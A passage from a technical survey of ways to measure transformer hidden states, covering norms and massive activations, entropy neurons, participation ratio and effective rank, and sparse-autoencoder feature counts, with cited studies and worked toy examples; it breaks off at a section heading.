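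The cancellation comes very late in some models. In Llama 3 8B it happens in the last of the 64 blocks, so every state from the start of the spike onwards contains the extreme values, except the last. Hugging Face's library normalises that last state, so an experimenter has to capture its raw length separately.

### Corrections for layer, model and outliers

The usual first correction is a z-score within one layer of one model:

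$$z_t=\frac{\lVert h_t\rVert-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the norms at layer ℓ over many positions. A z-score removes the growth with depth and any constant difference between models, but extreme tokens distort it. Suppose the first token of a 100-token text has a norm of 2,600, and the other 99 have norms averaging 20 with a standard deviation of 2. The mean over all 100 is then about 46 and the standard deviation about 257. A token with a norm of 26 gets a z-score of −0.08 when the first token is included and 3 when it is excluded.

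Researchers therefore commonly leave out the first token. StefanHex and TurnTrout left it out of their averaged plots. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) excludes the first position and end-of-text markers when computing the typical spread of GPT-2's states. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm rises from about 500 to 3,600 at the third layer, close to ten times that of other tokens.

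For models in the last row of the table above, dropping one position isn't enough. Dropping every affected position would fix the statistics but would remove some instances of "and", "of" and punctuation, which are the filler tokens the hypothesis is about. An alternative is to keep all positions except the first and compute the norm without the two or so affected coordinates. This changes the measure slightly at every token but doesn't bias the choice of tokens.

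A rule based on quartiles finds peaks without assuming that the extremes have been removed. If Q₁ and Q₃ are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the norms fall, a peak is any norm above

$$Q_3+1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)$$

In the example, if the ordinary norms follow a bell curve, the quartiles are about 18.7 and 21.3 and the threshold is about 25.4. The token with a norm of 26 counts as a peak, and the value of 2,600 barely moves the threshold. The rule still flags the first token, so that token must still be excluded. The rule also doesn't distinguish informative peaks from uninformative ones, since a bell curve alone would put about one token in 300 above the threshold.

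### What normalisation removes and what it leaves

RMSNorm gives the same result for h and for any positive multiple of h, because the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator. For example, ten times A is (30, 10, 10, 10), which has a norm of 34.6 but the same logits as A and the same lens entropy, 1.23 nats under the identity unembedding. Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero, which matters only for states close to zero. LayerNorm has the same property, but it also subtracts the mean. This turns B into (0, 0, 0, 0), so all of B's length lies in a direction that LayerNorm removes.

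Multiplying a hidden state by a factor greater than one partway through a running model reduces how much the next block changes its direction. The block receives the same normalised vector as before and produces the same output, but that output is added to a longer vector. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a block's computation as depending far more on the state's direction than on its scale.

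The invariance holds only when every coordinate grows by the same factor. Suppose the state has a part r that the unembedding reads and a perpendicular part u that it multiplies by zero. With the gains left out, the logits are

$$z=\sqrt d\,\frac{W r}{\sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^2+\lVert u\rVert^2}}$$

The unread part is missing from the numerator but still counts in the denominator, so it shrinks every logit. To see the effect, give B a fifth coordinate and give the Hadamard unembedding a fifth column of zeros:

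| Fifth coordinate | Norm | Top logit | Highest probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.24 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 4.47 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 5.66 | 1.58 | 0.62 | 1.08 |

The entropy in the first row differs from the 0.92 nats that B had with four coordinates because RMSNorm now rescales the state to a length of √5 instead of 2. As the fifth coordinate grows, the state gets longer and the distribution gets flatter, with its entropy approaching the maximum of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The unread fifth coordinate acts like the temperature setting in sampling. It divides all logits by the same number, so the ranking of the tokens never changes. The logits in the last row are those in the first row divided by 1.41.

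Adding length in the direction that the unembedding uses has the opposite effect. Doubling the first four coordinates of (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) raises the norm from 4.47 to 8.25 and lowers the entropy from 0.92 to 0.85 nats. A longer state can therefore give lower, higher or unchanged entropy, depending on the direction of the added length.

### Entropy neurons

Trained models use the unread directions. Each neuron in a feed-forward network adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by the neuron's activation. Earlier researchers noticed neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 whose vectors were unusually long but had hardly any direct effect on the logits, and called them entropy neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these neurons work.

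The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small turns 768 coordinates into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues decomposed this matrix into 768 perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly it responds to each, and found that the response drops almost to zero after about the 755th. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to the remaining dozen or so directions, which barely affect the logits directly.

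To test whether the neurons act through normalisation, they fixed one neuron at a time at its average activity on 25,600 tokens of web text and measured how much the prediction loss changed. They did this once with LayerNorm's divisor free to change and once with it held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results didn't differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. Fixing such neurons in LLaMA2 7B changed output entropy but rarely changed the top-ranked token, which is consistent with the five-coordinate example. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B.

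The entropy neurons seem to guard against overconfident predictions. When a passage of 100 random web tokens occurred twice in a row, GPT-2 Small's predictions were much more confident the second time, and the activity of several entropy neurons changed. When Stolfo and colleagues capped one of these neurons at its average activation from the first occurrence, output entropy fell by up to a further 70%. In ordinary text, the same neuron slightly worsened correct predictions but limited the loss when the model was confidently wrong.

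If this account is right, the neurons should have no effect in a model without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues built such models by replacing LayerNorm's divisor with a constant, one normalisation layer at a time, and fine-tuning after each replacement. The final loss on filtered text from a standard training corpus was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with LayerNorm, depending on model size. Fixing any of the three strongest entropy neurons at its average value raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

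Average output entropy also fell, from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy widened. Baroni and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of the entropy neurons may not explain all of this, because the rest of the network also had to handle inputs of varying length. Fine-tuning also contributed, since the neurons had already weakened in a control model that was fine-tuned in the same way but kept its LayerNorm.

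The two studies show that a longer last state can cause a flatter prediction, contrary to the assumption that a longer state is sharper. They don't show that longer states have higher entropy on average, because other components also change the length.

### Whether training makes confident states longer

There is a good argument for the opposite view, and it comes from image classifiers. A typical classifier multiplies its last feature vector by a weight matrix and applies the softmax, with no normalisation in between. Write the feature vector as a length r times a direction, and let aᵥ be the logit for class v when r = 1. The cross-entropy loss L, which is minus the log probability of the correct class y, changes with length as

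$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r}=-\Big(a_y-\sum_v p_v a_v\Big)$$

When the correct class has the highest logit, the bracket is positive and a longer vector reduces the loss. Training therefore favours long vectors for examples the classifier gets right and short ones for its confident mistakes, so length comes to reflect confidence. Without normalisation, B and the Hadamard unembedding give logits of (4, 0, 0, 0) and an entropy of 0.26 nats. Doubling B changes the logits to (8, 0, 0, 0) and lowers the entropy to 0.009 nats.

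The classifier argument fails when there is a final normalisation, because the logits no longer depend on r. The derivative is then zero, and cross-entropy doesn't directly favour a longer or shorter last state. The model can still become more confident by lengthening the part of the state that the unembedding uses, which makes the state longer, or by shrinking the part it doesn't use, which makes the state shorter. Confidence and length could therefore be related in a transformer, but the classifier argument doesn't establish whether the relation is positive or negative.

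GPT-2 without LayerNorm is an imperfect test of the link between hidden-state length and confidence, even though the argument for the link applies to it in full. Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm by fine-tuning with a penalty for differences in spread between positions, which works against any such link. They found that norms became more uniform across positions after the removal, with the first token's norm at about 300 to 500 throughout the network. The uniformity also appeared in runs without the penalty, but they report it by comparing the first token with the rest, not confident predictions with unconfident ones.

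A second version of the argument concerns hard predictions. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, who treat length as a signal of reasoning, link it to the pressure that cross-entropy exerts on difficult tokens. This predicts longer states where the model struggles, whereas the classifier argument predicts them where it is sure. One mechanism could be geometric. Since the loss doesn't depend on the last state's length, its gradient g is perpendicular to that state, and a step of size η against the gradient changes the squared length to

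$$\lVert h-\eta g\rVert^2=\lVert h\rVert^2+\eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2$$

Badly predicted tokens tend to have larger gradients, so their hidden states would lengthen more. But training adjusts weights that all tokens share rather than the hidden states themselves, so the added length needn't end up at the tokens that caused it.

Training can also lengthen states for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the next token. Normalisation divides by the length, so doubling a state's length halves the gradient passed back through it. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) uses this to explain massive activations. Some tokens, often the first, receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning, and the gradients of many later positions converge on them. Making these tokens' states very long reduces those gradients and stabilises training. When the researchers gave the model another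 way to control the gradients, the massive activations largely disappeared, but attention remained concentrated on the same kind of tokens.

### Token frequency and surprisal

The growth of length with depth is much better documented than the relation of length to a token's frequency or to its surprisal (minus the log of the probability the model gave it). In models that don't add position vectors to the embeddings, such as the Llama family, the state before the first layer is the token's embedding, so its length is the same at every occurrence of the token. If frequent and rare tokens have embeddings of different lengths, length in early layers may correlate with frequency for reasons unrelated to context. Comparing occurrences of the same token in different contexts would remove this correlation.

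Massive activations create another correlation, between a token's frequency and the length of its hidden state. In Mixtral-8x7B, they occur at delimiters and at the words "and" and "of", so some of the most frequent tokens in English have by far the longest states. In inputs of 4,096 tokens, these cases were mostly near the beginning. A small number of early positions could therefore produce a strong trend in a plot of average norm against frequency.

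A third complication is that a link between norm and the frequency of the generated token could really be a link between norm and entropy, since an uncertain model favours common tokens. In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found that the predicted distribution was closer to the overall token frequencies in the training data when output entropy was higher. They also identified neurons that shift each token's logit in proportion to its log frequency. These neurons change the logits directly rather than through the norm.

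For surprisal, it matters whether the norm comes from the state that predicts the token or from the one after it. For the predicting state, if the model samples from its unmodified distribution, the average surprisal of the drawn token is exactly the output entropy, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\lVert h\rVert,\ \text{surprisal})=\mathrm{Cov}(\lVert h\rVert,\ H)$$

In text the model generates this way, surprisal adds only random variation to whatever relation the norm has with entropy. The identity fails for text written by people, because their words don't follow the model's probabilities. It also fails for the state computed after the token. That state reflects surprise, but the curve that Asvin G. and Lindsey found doesn't establish whether a surprising token makes the vector longer.

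## Participation ratio and effective rank

Participation ratio and effective rank turn a set of unequal contributions into an effective number, just as exp(H) does for candidate tokens. The rank of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions they span. A single non-zero vector always has rank one, so its rank can't distinguish one token from another. To give each token an "effective rank", a researcher can either count the coordinates that contribute most of its state's length, or include the states at other positions and count the directions that the whole set spans.

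### Counting the coordinates of one state

The coordinate participation ratio of a hidden state is

$$\mathrm{PR}(h)=\frac{\big(\sum_i h_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i h_i^4}$$

The ratio ranges from 1 to d, and it equals k when k coordinates have the same magnitude and the rest are zero. Multiplying the state by a nonzero constant changes its norm but not the ratio.

For A = (3, 1, 1, 1), the squares sum to 12 and the fourth powers to 84, so the participation ratio is 144/84, or 1.71. For B = (2, 2, 2, 2), it is 256/64, or 4. A is therefore sharper by this measure, while B is sharper by the norm.

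Dividing each squared coordinate by the squared norm gives shares that add up to one, like probabilities. The participation ratio is the exponential of their Rényi entropy at α = 2. Using the exponential of their Shannon entropy instead gives A 2.3 effective coordinates, because Shannon entropy gives more weight to the three small ones.

A high ratio should also be compared with a baseline, the ratio for a vector pointing in a random direction. Such a vector has some large coordinates by chance, and its ratio is about (d + 2)/3. For a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, that is about 1,366, so a ratio of 1,300 isn't evidence of concentration.

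### Axes and outlier coordinates

The ratio depends on the axes used to describe the state. Multiplying B by the Hadamard matrix divided by 2 gives (4, 0, 0, 0) and lowers its ratio from 4 to 1, while A keeps its ratio of 1.71. B now counts as sharper than A, even though a network with matching weights could make the same predictions from the rotated states.

The coordinates of a real transformer aren't completely arbitrary, since the gains in its normalisation layers act on each one separately. But these gains also make the ratio depend on where in the network a researcher measures it. With gains of (1/3, 1, 1, 1), RMSNorm would turn A into a state with four equal coordinates, raising the ratio from 1.71 to 4.

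Outlier coordinates cause a larger problem. If one coordinate holds a share s of the squared length, the participation ratio can't exceed 1/s². Suppose a state has 4,095 equal coordinates and one that is 64 times as large. That one holds about half of the squared length, so the ratio is only about 4. A massive activation lowers the ratio almost to 1, so the lowest values in a text may simply identify the tokens with massive activations.

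Leaving out the affected coordinates, as with the norm, solves this. Another option is to standardise every coordinate by its mean and standard deviation over a large corpus, but the ratio then describes how many coordinates are unusual for the model at that token, whatever their raw size.

### Token rankings across depth

Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, tested whether tokens keep their relative concentration from the first state to the last. For Pythia-160M, a small open model, Quemy used 25,000 Wikipedia articles cut to 128 tokens and averaged the hidden states at all positions where a given token came next. The average for "dog" includes the state at "the" in "he walked the dog" and the state at "her" in "she fed her dog". This produced an averaged state at each of 13 depths for 25,268 tokens.

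In Pythia-160M, tokens with relatively concentrated averages at the start tended to have relatively spread-out ones at the end, with a rank correlation of −0.59 between their starting and ending coordinate participation ratios. The reversal happened only at the last layer. In the larger Pythia-410M, the correlation was +0.59, so the ranking largely held.

The norm was no more consistent, with correlations of −0.17 and +0.47. By contrast, the cosine between a token's average and the mean of all tokens kept its ranking well in both models. Quemy concludes that the results for norm and participation ratio need confirmation in more models.

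Quemy's last step includes the final normalisation, which rescales each coordinate by its own gain. This could contribute to the reversal in Pythia-160M, although the same step didn't reverse the ranking in Pythia-410M. A token that looks concentrated before normalisation may not look concentrated after it.

These correlations describe averages and may not hold for single states. The four states (4, 0, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0, 0), (0, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4) each have a participation ratio of 1, but their average, (1, 1, 1, 1), has a ratio of 4. Averaging can therefore hide all of the concentration in individual states.

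The amount of averaging also depends on token frequency. For tokens seen five times, the noise left in the final average was about 40% of the typical distance between tokens, compared with 2% for tokens seen more than a thousand times. Some of the ranking could therefore reflect how common a token is.

### Entropy of a softmax over the coordinates

Concentration can also be computed by applying a softmax to the coordinates themselves and taking the entropy of the result:

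$$q_i=\frac{e^{h_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h_j/\tau}},\qquad H_{\mathrm{coord}}=-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i$$

Applying a softmax to the hidden state's coordinates is equivalent to using the logit lens without normalisation and with the identity matrix as the unembedding. It treats coordinates like vocabulary tokens, but a coordinate's value isn't a score for anything in particular. The temperature τ is a free choice, and dividing the state by τ rescales its length.

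| State (τ = 1) | Entropy (nats) | Effective coordinates | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A divided by 10 | 1.38 | 3.98 | 1.71 |
| A | 0.92 | 2.50 | 1.71 |
| A multiplied by 2 | 0.26 | 1.30 | 1.71 |
| A with all signs reversed | 1.23 | 3.42 | 1.71 |

The same direction can therefore look almost flat or very sharp, depending on the vector's length. Reversing the signs also changes the result, because the softmax gives far more weight to large positive coordinates than to large negative ones, even though both contribute equally to the norm.

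In a full-sized state, length can affect the softmax entropy more than anything else does. If the coordinates are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the entropy is approximately ln d − σ²/2 while σ is small. The effective number of coordinates is about 98% of d at σ = 0.2 and about 61% at σ = 1. So where hidden states get longer with depth, the entropy falls even if their direction stays the same. Normalising the state first removes this trend, but the result still depends on τ and on the axes.

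### Counting the directions of several states

A window effective rank starts from w hidden states from the same layer, stacked as the rows of a matrix X. The Gram matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of states. Its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_w, divide the total squared length of the states among perpendicular directions, and both rank formulas use the shares:

$$p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j},\qquad R_{\mathrm{ent}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad R_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

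The entropy form is the effective rank that Roy and Vetterli defined in 2007. The other form is another participation ratio, computed over directions instead of coordinates. Rotating all the states together changes neither form, so window rank does not depend on the choice of axes.

Subtracting the mean state from every row first turns the Gram matrix into a covariance matrix across positions, up to a constant factor. The more familiar covariance matrix of the d coordinates has the same non-zero eigenvalues, again up to a constant factor, so it gives the same ranks.

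For the window containing A and B, the Gram matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}12&12\\12&16\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 26.17 and 1.83, or 93.5% and 6.5% of the total. The participation ratio is 1.14 and the effective rank is 1.27. A and B point in similar directions, so together they count as little more than one direction.

| Window of two states | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
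| A and B, uncentred | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| A and B, uncentred, each rescaled to length 1 | 1.14 | 1.28 |
| A and ten times B, uncentred | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| A and B, centred | 1 | 1 |

A window of two different states has rank one after centring, because subtracting their mean leaves two vectors that are negatives of each other. More generally, a centred window of w states has rank at most w − 1.

Formulas may also differ in whether they square the singular values of X, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues above. The entropy formula gives 1.27 for A and B with squared values and 1.67 with unsquared values. Readers can't tell from the term "effective rank" alone which calculation a researcher used.

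### Rank across the layers of a prompt

In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) applied the entropy form to complete prompts. For each layer, Eliasof subtracted the mean state, computed the dot products between all positions and divided them by d. This gives a token covariance map with one row and one column per token position. Blocks of the map show how parts of the prompt, such as the context and the answer options, relate to each other. The map's effective rank summarises how many directions the positions span.

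The study covered 14 models from four families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, with 19,880 combinations of model and prompt. Effective rank fell to a minimum inside the network and then rose towards the output. In Pythia-410M, effective rank was nearly constant across layers before training and the minimum developed during training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

The set of states was narrowest long before the model most clearly favoured the correct option. In Qwen2.5-7B, the minimum came at about 11% of the depth, whereas the accuracy of answers read from intermediate layers peaked at about 74%. When Eliasof included effective rank among several geometric summaries, it didn't consistently predict which individual answers were correct.

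Quemy's averages are consistent with hidden states varying along fewer directions in the middle layers than at either end. A fixed set of 16 directions captured 12% of the variance at the start of Pythia-160M, 79% in the middle and 52% at the output. But Quemy chose those directions by pooling all layers, so they may just fit the middle layers best.

Eliasof's profile is the opposite of the rise and fall that Lombardo and colleagues found. Both studies included Qwen2.5 models, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers selected and processed the hidden states. No single depth profile of effective rank applies to every set of hidden states.

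### Centring and row normalisation

Eliasof repeated the analysis with four versions of the measure. In the table, an interior minimum means that the rank was lowest somewhere between the two ends of the network, and the rise is the difference in rank between that minimum and the last layer.

| Version | Prompts with an interior minimum | Mean rise in effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Token covariance (centred) | 99.97% | 23.2 |
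| Rank computed directly from the hidden states | 99.79% | 52.6 |
| Centred, then each row rescaled to length 1 | 91.3% | 15.9 |
| Uncentred Gram matrix | 85.7% | 7.6 |

The low point is fairly robust, but the size of the later rise varies sevenfold. Hidden states at different positions usually share a large component. Without centring, this component accounts for much of the total squared length and makes the set look nearly one-dimensional. Centring removes it and leaves only the differences between positions.

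Rescaling the rows prevents long states from dominating. When B became ten times as long in the toy example, the uncentred participation ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.00, although the angle between the states hadn't changed. Rescaling restores the original value. But it also gives states with small, possibly random differences the same weight as the rest, so it isn't always an improvement.

The order of centring and rescaling also matters. Rescaling first compares the directions of the full states, while rescaling after centring, as Eliasof did, compares the directions in which the states differ from their mean.

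Seven properties of the prompts and hidden states, including prompt length, tokenisation and the root mean square of the states, explained only 5% of the variation in the depth of the minimum but 62% in the size of the rise. One prompt may therefore have a higher rank than another mostly because its text is longer.

A few positions can also make uncentred ranks collapse. Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026), in *Variable-Width Transformers*, computed the entropy of the squared singular values and divided it by ln r, where r is the rank of the state matrix. This normalised entropy is 0 if all states lie along one direction and 1 if they spread evenly over r directions. At r = 1,600, a value of 0.5 corresponds to 40 effective directions and 0.1 to about 2.

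Wu and colleagues trained a standard 40-layer model with 2 billion parameters and 1,600 coordinates per state, then measured it on about 253,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. In the middle layers, the normalised entropy fell nearly to zero, which they interpret as a collapse of the token representations into very few directions. A model with a similar number of parameters but narrower middle layers had higher normalised entropy from its bottleneck to its output and predicted text slightly better.

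Their formula doesn't include centring, however, and an uncentred rank can be close to one even when most states are diverse. Suppose 99 states of length 20 are all perpendicular to each other, and one more state has length 2,600. The long state holds more than 99% of the total squared length, so the participation ratio is 1.01 and the effective rank is 1.06. Without that state, both are 99. Centring would barely help here, because the long state is also far from the mean. Removing it or rescaling all the states to the same length would reveal the other directions.

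### Number of directions and size of differences

After centring, rank measures how many directions the states differ in, but not how large the differences are. Shrinking every difference to a thousandth of its size leaves the rank unchanged, so a window of almost identical states can have a high centred rank.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for 50 metaphors on each of 12 topics and used a separate embedding model to turn each complete answer into one vector. Answers from the same model were most similar for "time", with an average cosine of 0.854, yet "time" was the second most diverse topic by effective rank and the most diverse by participation ratio. Most answers compared time to a river, and the small differences among them pointed in many directions.

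The same could happen to hidden states in a window. If a model represents nearly the same thing at ten successive positions, the centred rank may mostly count directions of minor variation, while the uncentred rank would be close to one. Neither result alone would show that the model had reached a decision.

### Why the two rank formulas diverge

The participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank, and the two are equal only when all non-zero eigenvalues are equal. The participation ratio squares each eigenvalue's share of the total, so the largest eigenvalues mostly determine it, while the effective rank gives more weight to a long tail of small eigenvalues. If one direction holds half of the squared length and 100 others divide the rest equally, the participation ratio is about 4 and the effective rank is 20.

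A tail can also make the result depend on how many eigenvalues the window provides. Suppose the eigenvalues fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on:

| Number of eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 34 | 180 |

With ten times as many eigenvalues, the participation ratio roughly doubles, while the effective rank more than quadruples. Comparing effective ranks between windows of different lengths is therefore particularly risky.

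Schaeffer and colleagues found long tails in their answer embeddings. The two largest directions accounted for only 25% to 41% of the variance for a topic, and it took 60 to 110 directions to reach 90%. When they changed the prompt from a metaphor "about" time to one "involving" time, effective rank rose by 3.4 to 4.6 and the participation ratio by 0.9 to 1.1. Both measures indicated more diversity, but effective rank rose more than three times as much.

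### Window length during generation

A single token can change a window's effective rank less as the window gets longer. Suppose all earlier states point in one direction and the newest state, of equal length, is perpendicular to them. The participation ratio of an uncentred window is then 2 for 2 states, 1.22 for 10 and 1.01 for 200, although the newest state is equally distinctive in each case.

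A short sliding window responds more strongly, but a distinctive state affects the score at every position until it leaves the window. Its departure can then lower the rank even if nothing unusual happens at the newest token. Comparing the rank with and without the newest state would show that token's effect more directly. For two states of equal length, the uncentred rank depends only on the cosine between them.

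In *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens*, Jain and Rappazzo (2025) trained versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B with reinforcement learning on reasoning puzzles. Ordinary versions fed one sampled token back into the model at each step, while the others fed back a weighted mixture of several token embeddings. Jain and Rappazzo then calculated the entropy of the eigenvalues of the uncentred Gram matrix at several layers, using a window that grew from 1 to 200 generated positions.

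On four tasks, entropy was generally higher with mixtures than with ordinary generation, and the gap tended to widen as the text grew. Jain and Rappazzo suggest that mixtures retain more information in the hidden states, which could explain why mixtures do better on many tasks. On puzzles about rotating a coloured cube, the two mixture methods reached about 25% accuracy, compared with 21% for ordinary generation.

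But the entropy was unusually high on a self-reference task where mixtures did worse, with accuracies of 24.5% and 16.2% compared with 30.4%, so more directions can accompany better or worse reasoning. The mixtures also changed the model's inputs, so a higher entropy may partly reflect more varied input vectors.

Eliasof also examined 3,200 generated answers from three models. The study ran successively longer beginnings of each answer back through the model and found the same fall and rise in effective rank across layers at every stage. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and task, the rise was larger for the complete text than for the question alone. A longer text can span more directions, so the larger rise doesn't show that the model's states became more varied at the later tokens.

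### Participation ratio and implausible words

*In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) compares the participation ratio of plausible and implausible sentences. It uses Phi-2, a 32-layer Microsoft model, and 1,520 sentences in matched pairs such as "The baker near the school bakes bread" and "The baker near the school bakes sunlight". At each layer, it joins all the hidden states of a sentence into one long vector. It then computes the covariance across sentences within each group and takes the participation ratio of the eigenvalues.

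The implausible group had the higher participation ratio in layers 1 to 6, with the largest gap, 1.9 dimensions, at layer 5. The two groups converged at layer 12, after which the implausible group had a slightly lower ratio. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou suggest that the model's activity first spreads over more directions while it processes the unexpected word and later narrows to fewer. They report no significance test for the difference in participation ratio.

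The early gap may simply reflect greater variety among the implausible nouns. The paired sentences differ only in their last noun, and the causal mask prevents that noun from changing the states at earlier tokens, so any difference between the groups must come from the states at the noun or after it. In early layers, states still largely represent the input word, so a more varied set of nouns would produce a higher ratio even if the model hadn't detected anything odd.

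A separate test is consistent with this explanation. A classifier that used the average activation of each sentence could reliably distinguish plausible from implausible sentences only in layers 18 to 30, with a peak AUROC of 0.72 at layer 22. At layer 5, where the gap in participation ratio was largest, it did no better than chance. The classifier had only one number per sentence, so it could have missed a signal in the early layers. The participation ratio in this experiment describes a group of 760 sentences, so it can't be assigned to "sunlight" or any other single token.

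## Number of active sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. The feature count, or L0, is the number of features with a non-zero activation at one position. Many features match something a person can name. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose hidden state might combine features for "country", "North America", "noun" and "starts with C". If every active feature stood for one concept, L0 would be the number of concepts a state combines, but it would still be unclear whether a sharp state should combine few or many.

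### Encoder, decoder and count

An SAE processes a hidden state h in three steps, and the count is the number of non-zero values after the second:

$$a=W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h-b_{\mathrm{dec}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}},\qquad z=\sigma(a),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{dec}},\qquad L_0=\#\{i:z_i>0\}$$

The encoder gives every feature a score, aᵢ. The sparsity rule σ sets most scores to zero, and the values that remain are the activations z. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, usually of length 1, by its activation and sums the results to reconstruct the state as ĥ. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² while limiting how many features are active or how large their activations are.

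There are many more features than coordinates. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2, whose smallest version has 768 coordinates per state. The feature directions can't all be perpendicular in a space that small, and many different sums of them can give the same state.

The number of active features depends on the autoencoder's list of features as well as on the hidden state. For example, the invented states A = (3, 1, 1, 1) and B = (2, 2, 2, 2) each need four features if the only features are the four coordinate axes. Adding a fifth feature in the direction (½, ½, ½, ½) makes B sparser than A without changing either state. B then needs only the new feature, at an activation of 4, while A needs the new feature and the first axis, each at an activation of 2.

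Papers usually report L0, the number of active features, as an average over many tokens, so the reported value describes the SAE. The score for a single token is its count before averaging. The SAE's sparsity rule determines whether that count can vary between tokens.

### Rules that fix the count and rules that let it vary

The oldest rule, ReLU, keeps every positive score. During training, a penalty on the sum of the activations reduces the number of active features but doesn't cap it. JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each feature. With either rule, a token's count depends only on its own hidden state and can vary from token to token.

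A TopK sparse autoencoder keeps the k features with the highest scores at each token, so the count is the same for every token unless some have fewer than k positive scores. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) often saw counts below k on Pythia-160M when they set k to 640, but not at values from 20 to 320.

BatchTopK keeps the N × k highest feature scores across a batch of N tokens. Tokens have k active features on average, but the number varies between tokens. Ayonrinde (2024) independently proposed nearly the same rule, called "mutual choice", in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, along with a second rule called "feature choice". Under feature choice, each feature is active at a preset number of tokens in the batch, those where it scores highest. Common features get more tokens than rare ones, and every feature is used.

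Two invented tokens with four feature scores each show how much the rule matters:

P: (5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)

Q: (−1, 2, 2, 1)

| Rule | Setting | Count for P | Count for Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | None | 4 | 3 |
| JumpReLU | Threshold of 0.5 for every feature | 1 | 3 |
| TopK | k = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| BatchTopK | k = 2, with P and Q as the batch | 1 | 3 |
| Feature choice | One token per feature, same batch | 1 | 3 |

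Under ReLU, P has more active features than Q, while under three of the other rules it has fewer.

Under the batch rules, a token's count depends on which other tokens are in the batch. These may include later tokens in the same text, which can't affect the token's hidden state. If the batch contains only one token, BatchTopK becomes TopK. Replacing the rule with a fixed threshold after training solves both problems. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe this conversion for BatchTopK, with one threshold for all features, and Ayonrinde recommends something similar for single tokens and sequences. Anyone using the count needs to know both the rule the SAE was trained with and the rule it applied when processing the text.

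In AdaptiveK, a second model determines the count. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, rate the complexity of 250,000 passages from 0 to 10, based on vocabulary, syntax, density of ideas and similar criteria. They then fitted a linear probe that predicts this rating, c, from the hidden state at the passage's last token. The prediction sets k for an otherwise ordinary TopK rule:

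$$k=20+\frac{300}{1+e^{-6(c/10-0.5)}}$$

A predicted complexity of 3.18 gives 95 features, and one of 8.91 gives 294.

### Counts, weights and activation strengths

The count treats all active features alike. The activations (5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) have a count of 4, but the first accounts for nearly all of their squared total. Their participation ratio, computed over activations instead of coordinates, is

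$$\frac{(25+3\times0.01)^2}{625+3\times0.0001}\approx1.002$$

For Q, ReLU leaves (0, 2, 2, 1), which has 3 active features and a participation ratio of 2.45. P therefore has more active features than Q but is much more concentrated. The exponential of the Shannon entropy, computed from each activation's share of the unsquared total, is 1.3 effective features for P.

Weak activations may be noise. Ayonrinde describes those that ReLU lets through as possible false positives that inflate L0, which would be a reason to weight features by activation or apply a threshold. Weighting assumes that larger activations matter more, which Ayonrinde calls the monotonic importance heuristic and supports with an informal argument. When every feature's direction has length 1, a feature with a small activation can change the reconstruction only slightly. But a small change can still affect the model's output,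 and features may have different natural scales, so an activation of 0.5 may be strong for one feature and weak for another.

The number of active features (L0) is separate from how strongly they activate. Many studies report the activation strength of a few selected features, which can be informative even if L0 isn't. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found two features near the end of Gemma 2 2B whose combined activation correlates strongly with output entropy. These two features can change L0 by at most two, so a correlation between entropy and the strength of selected features is not evidence that L0 also correlates with entropy.

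### Two readings of a low count

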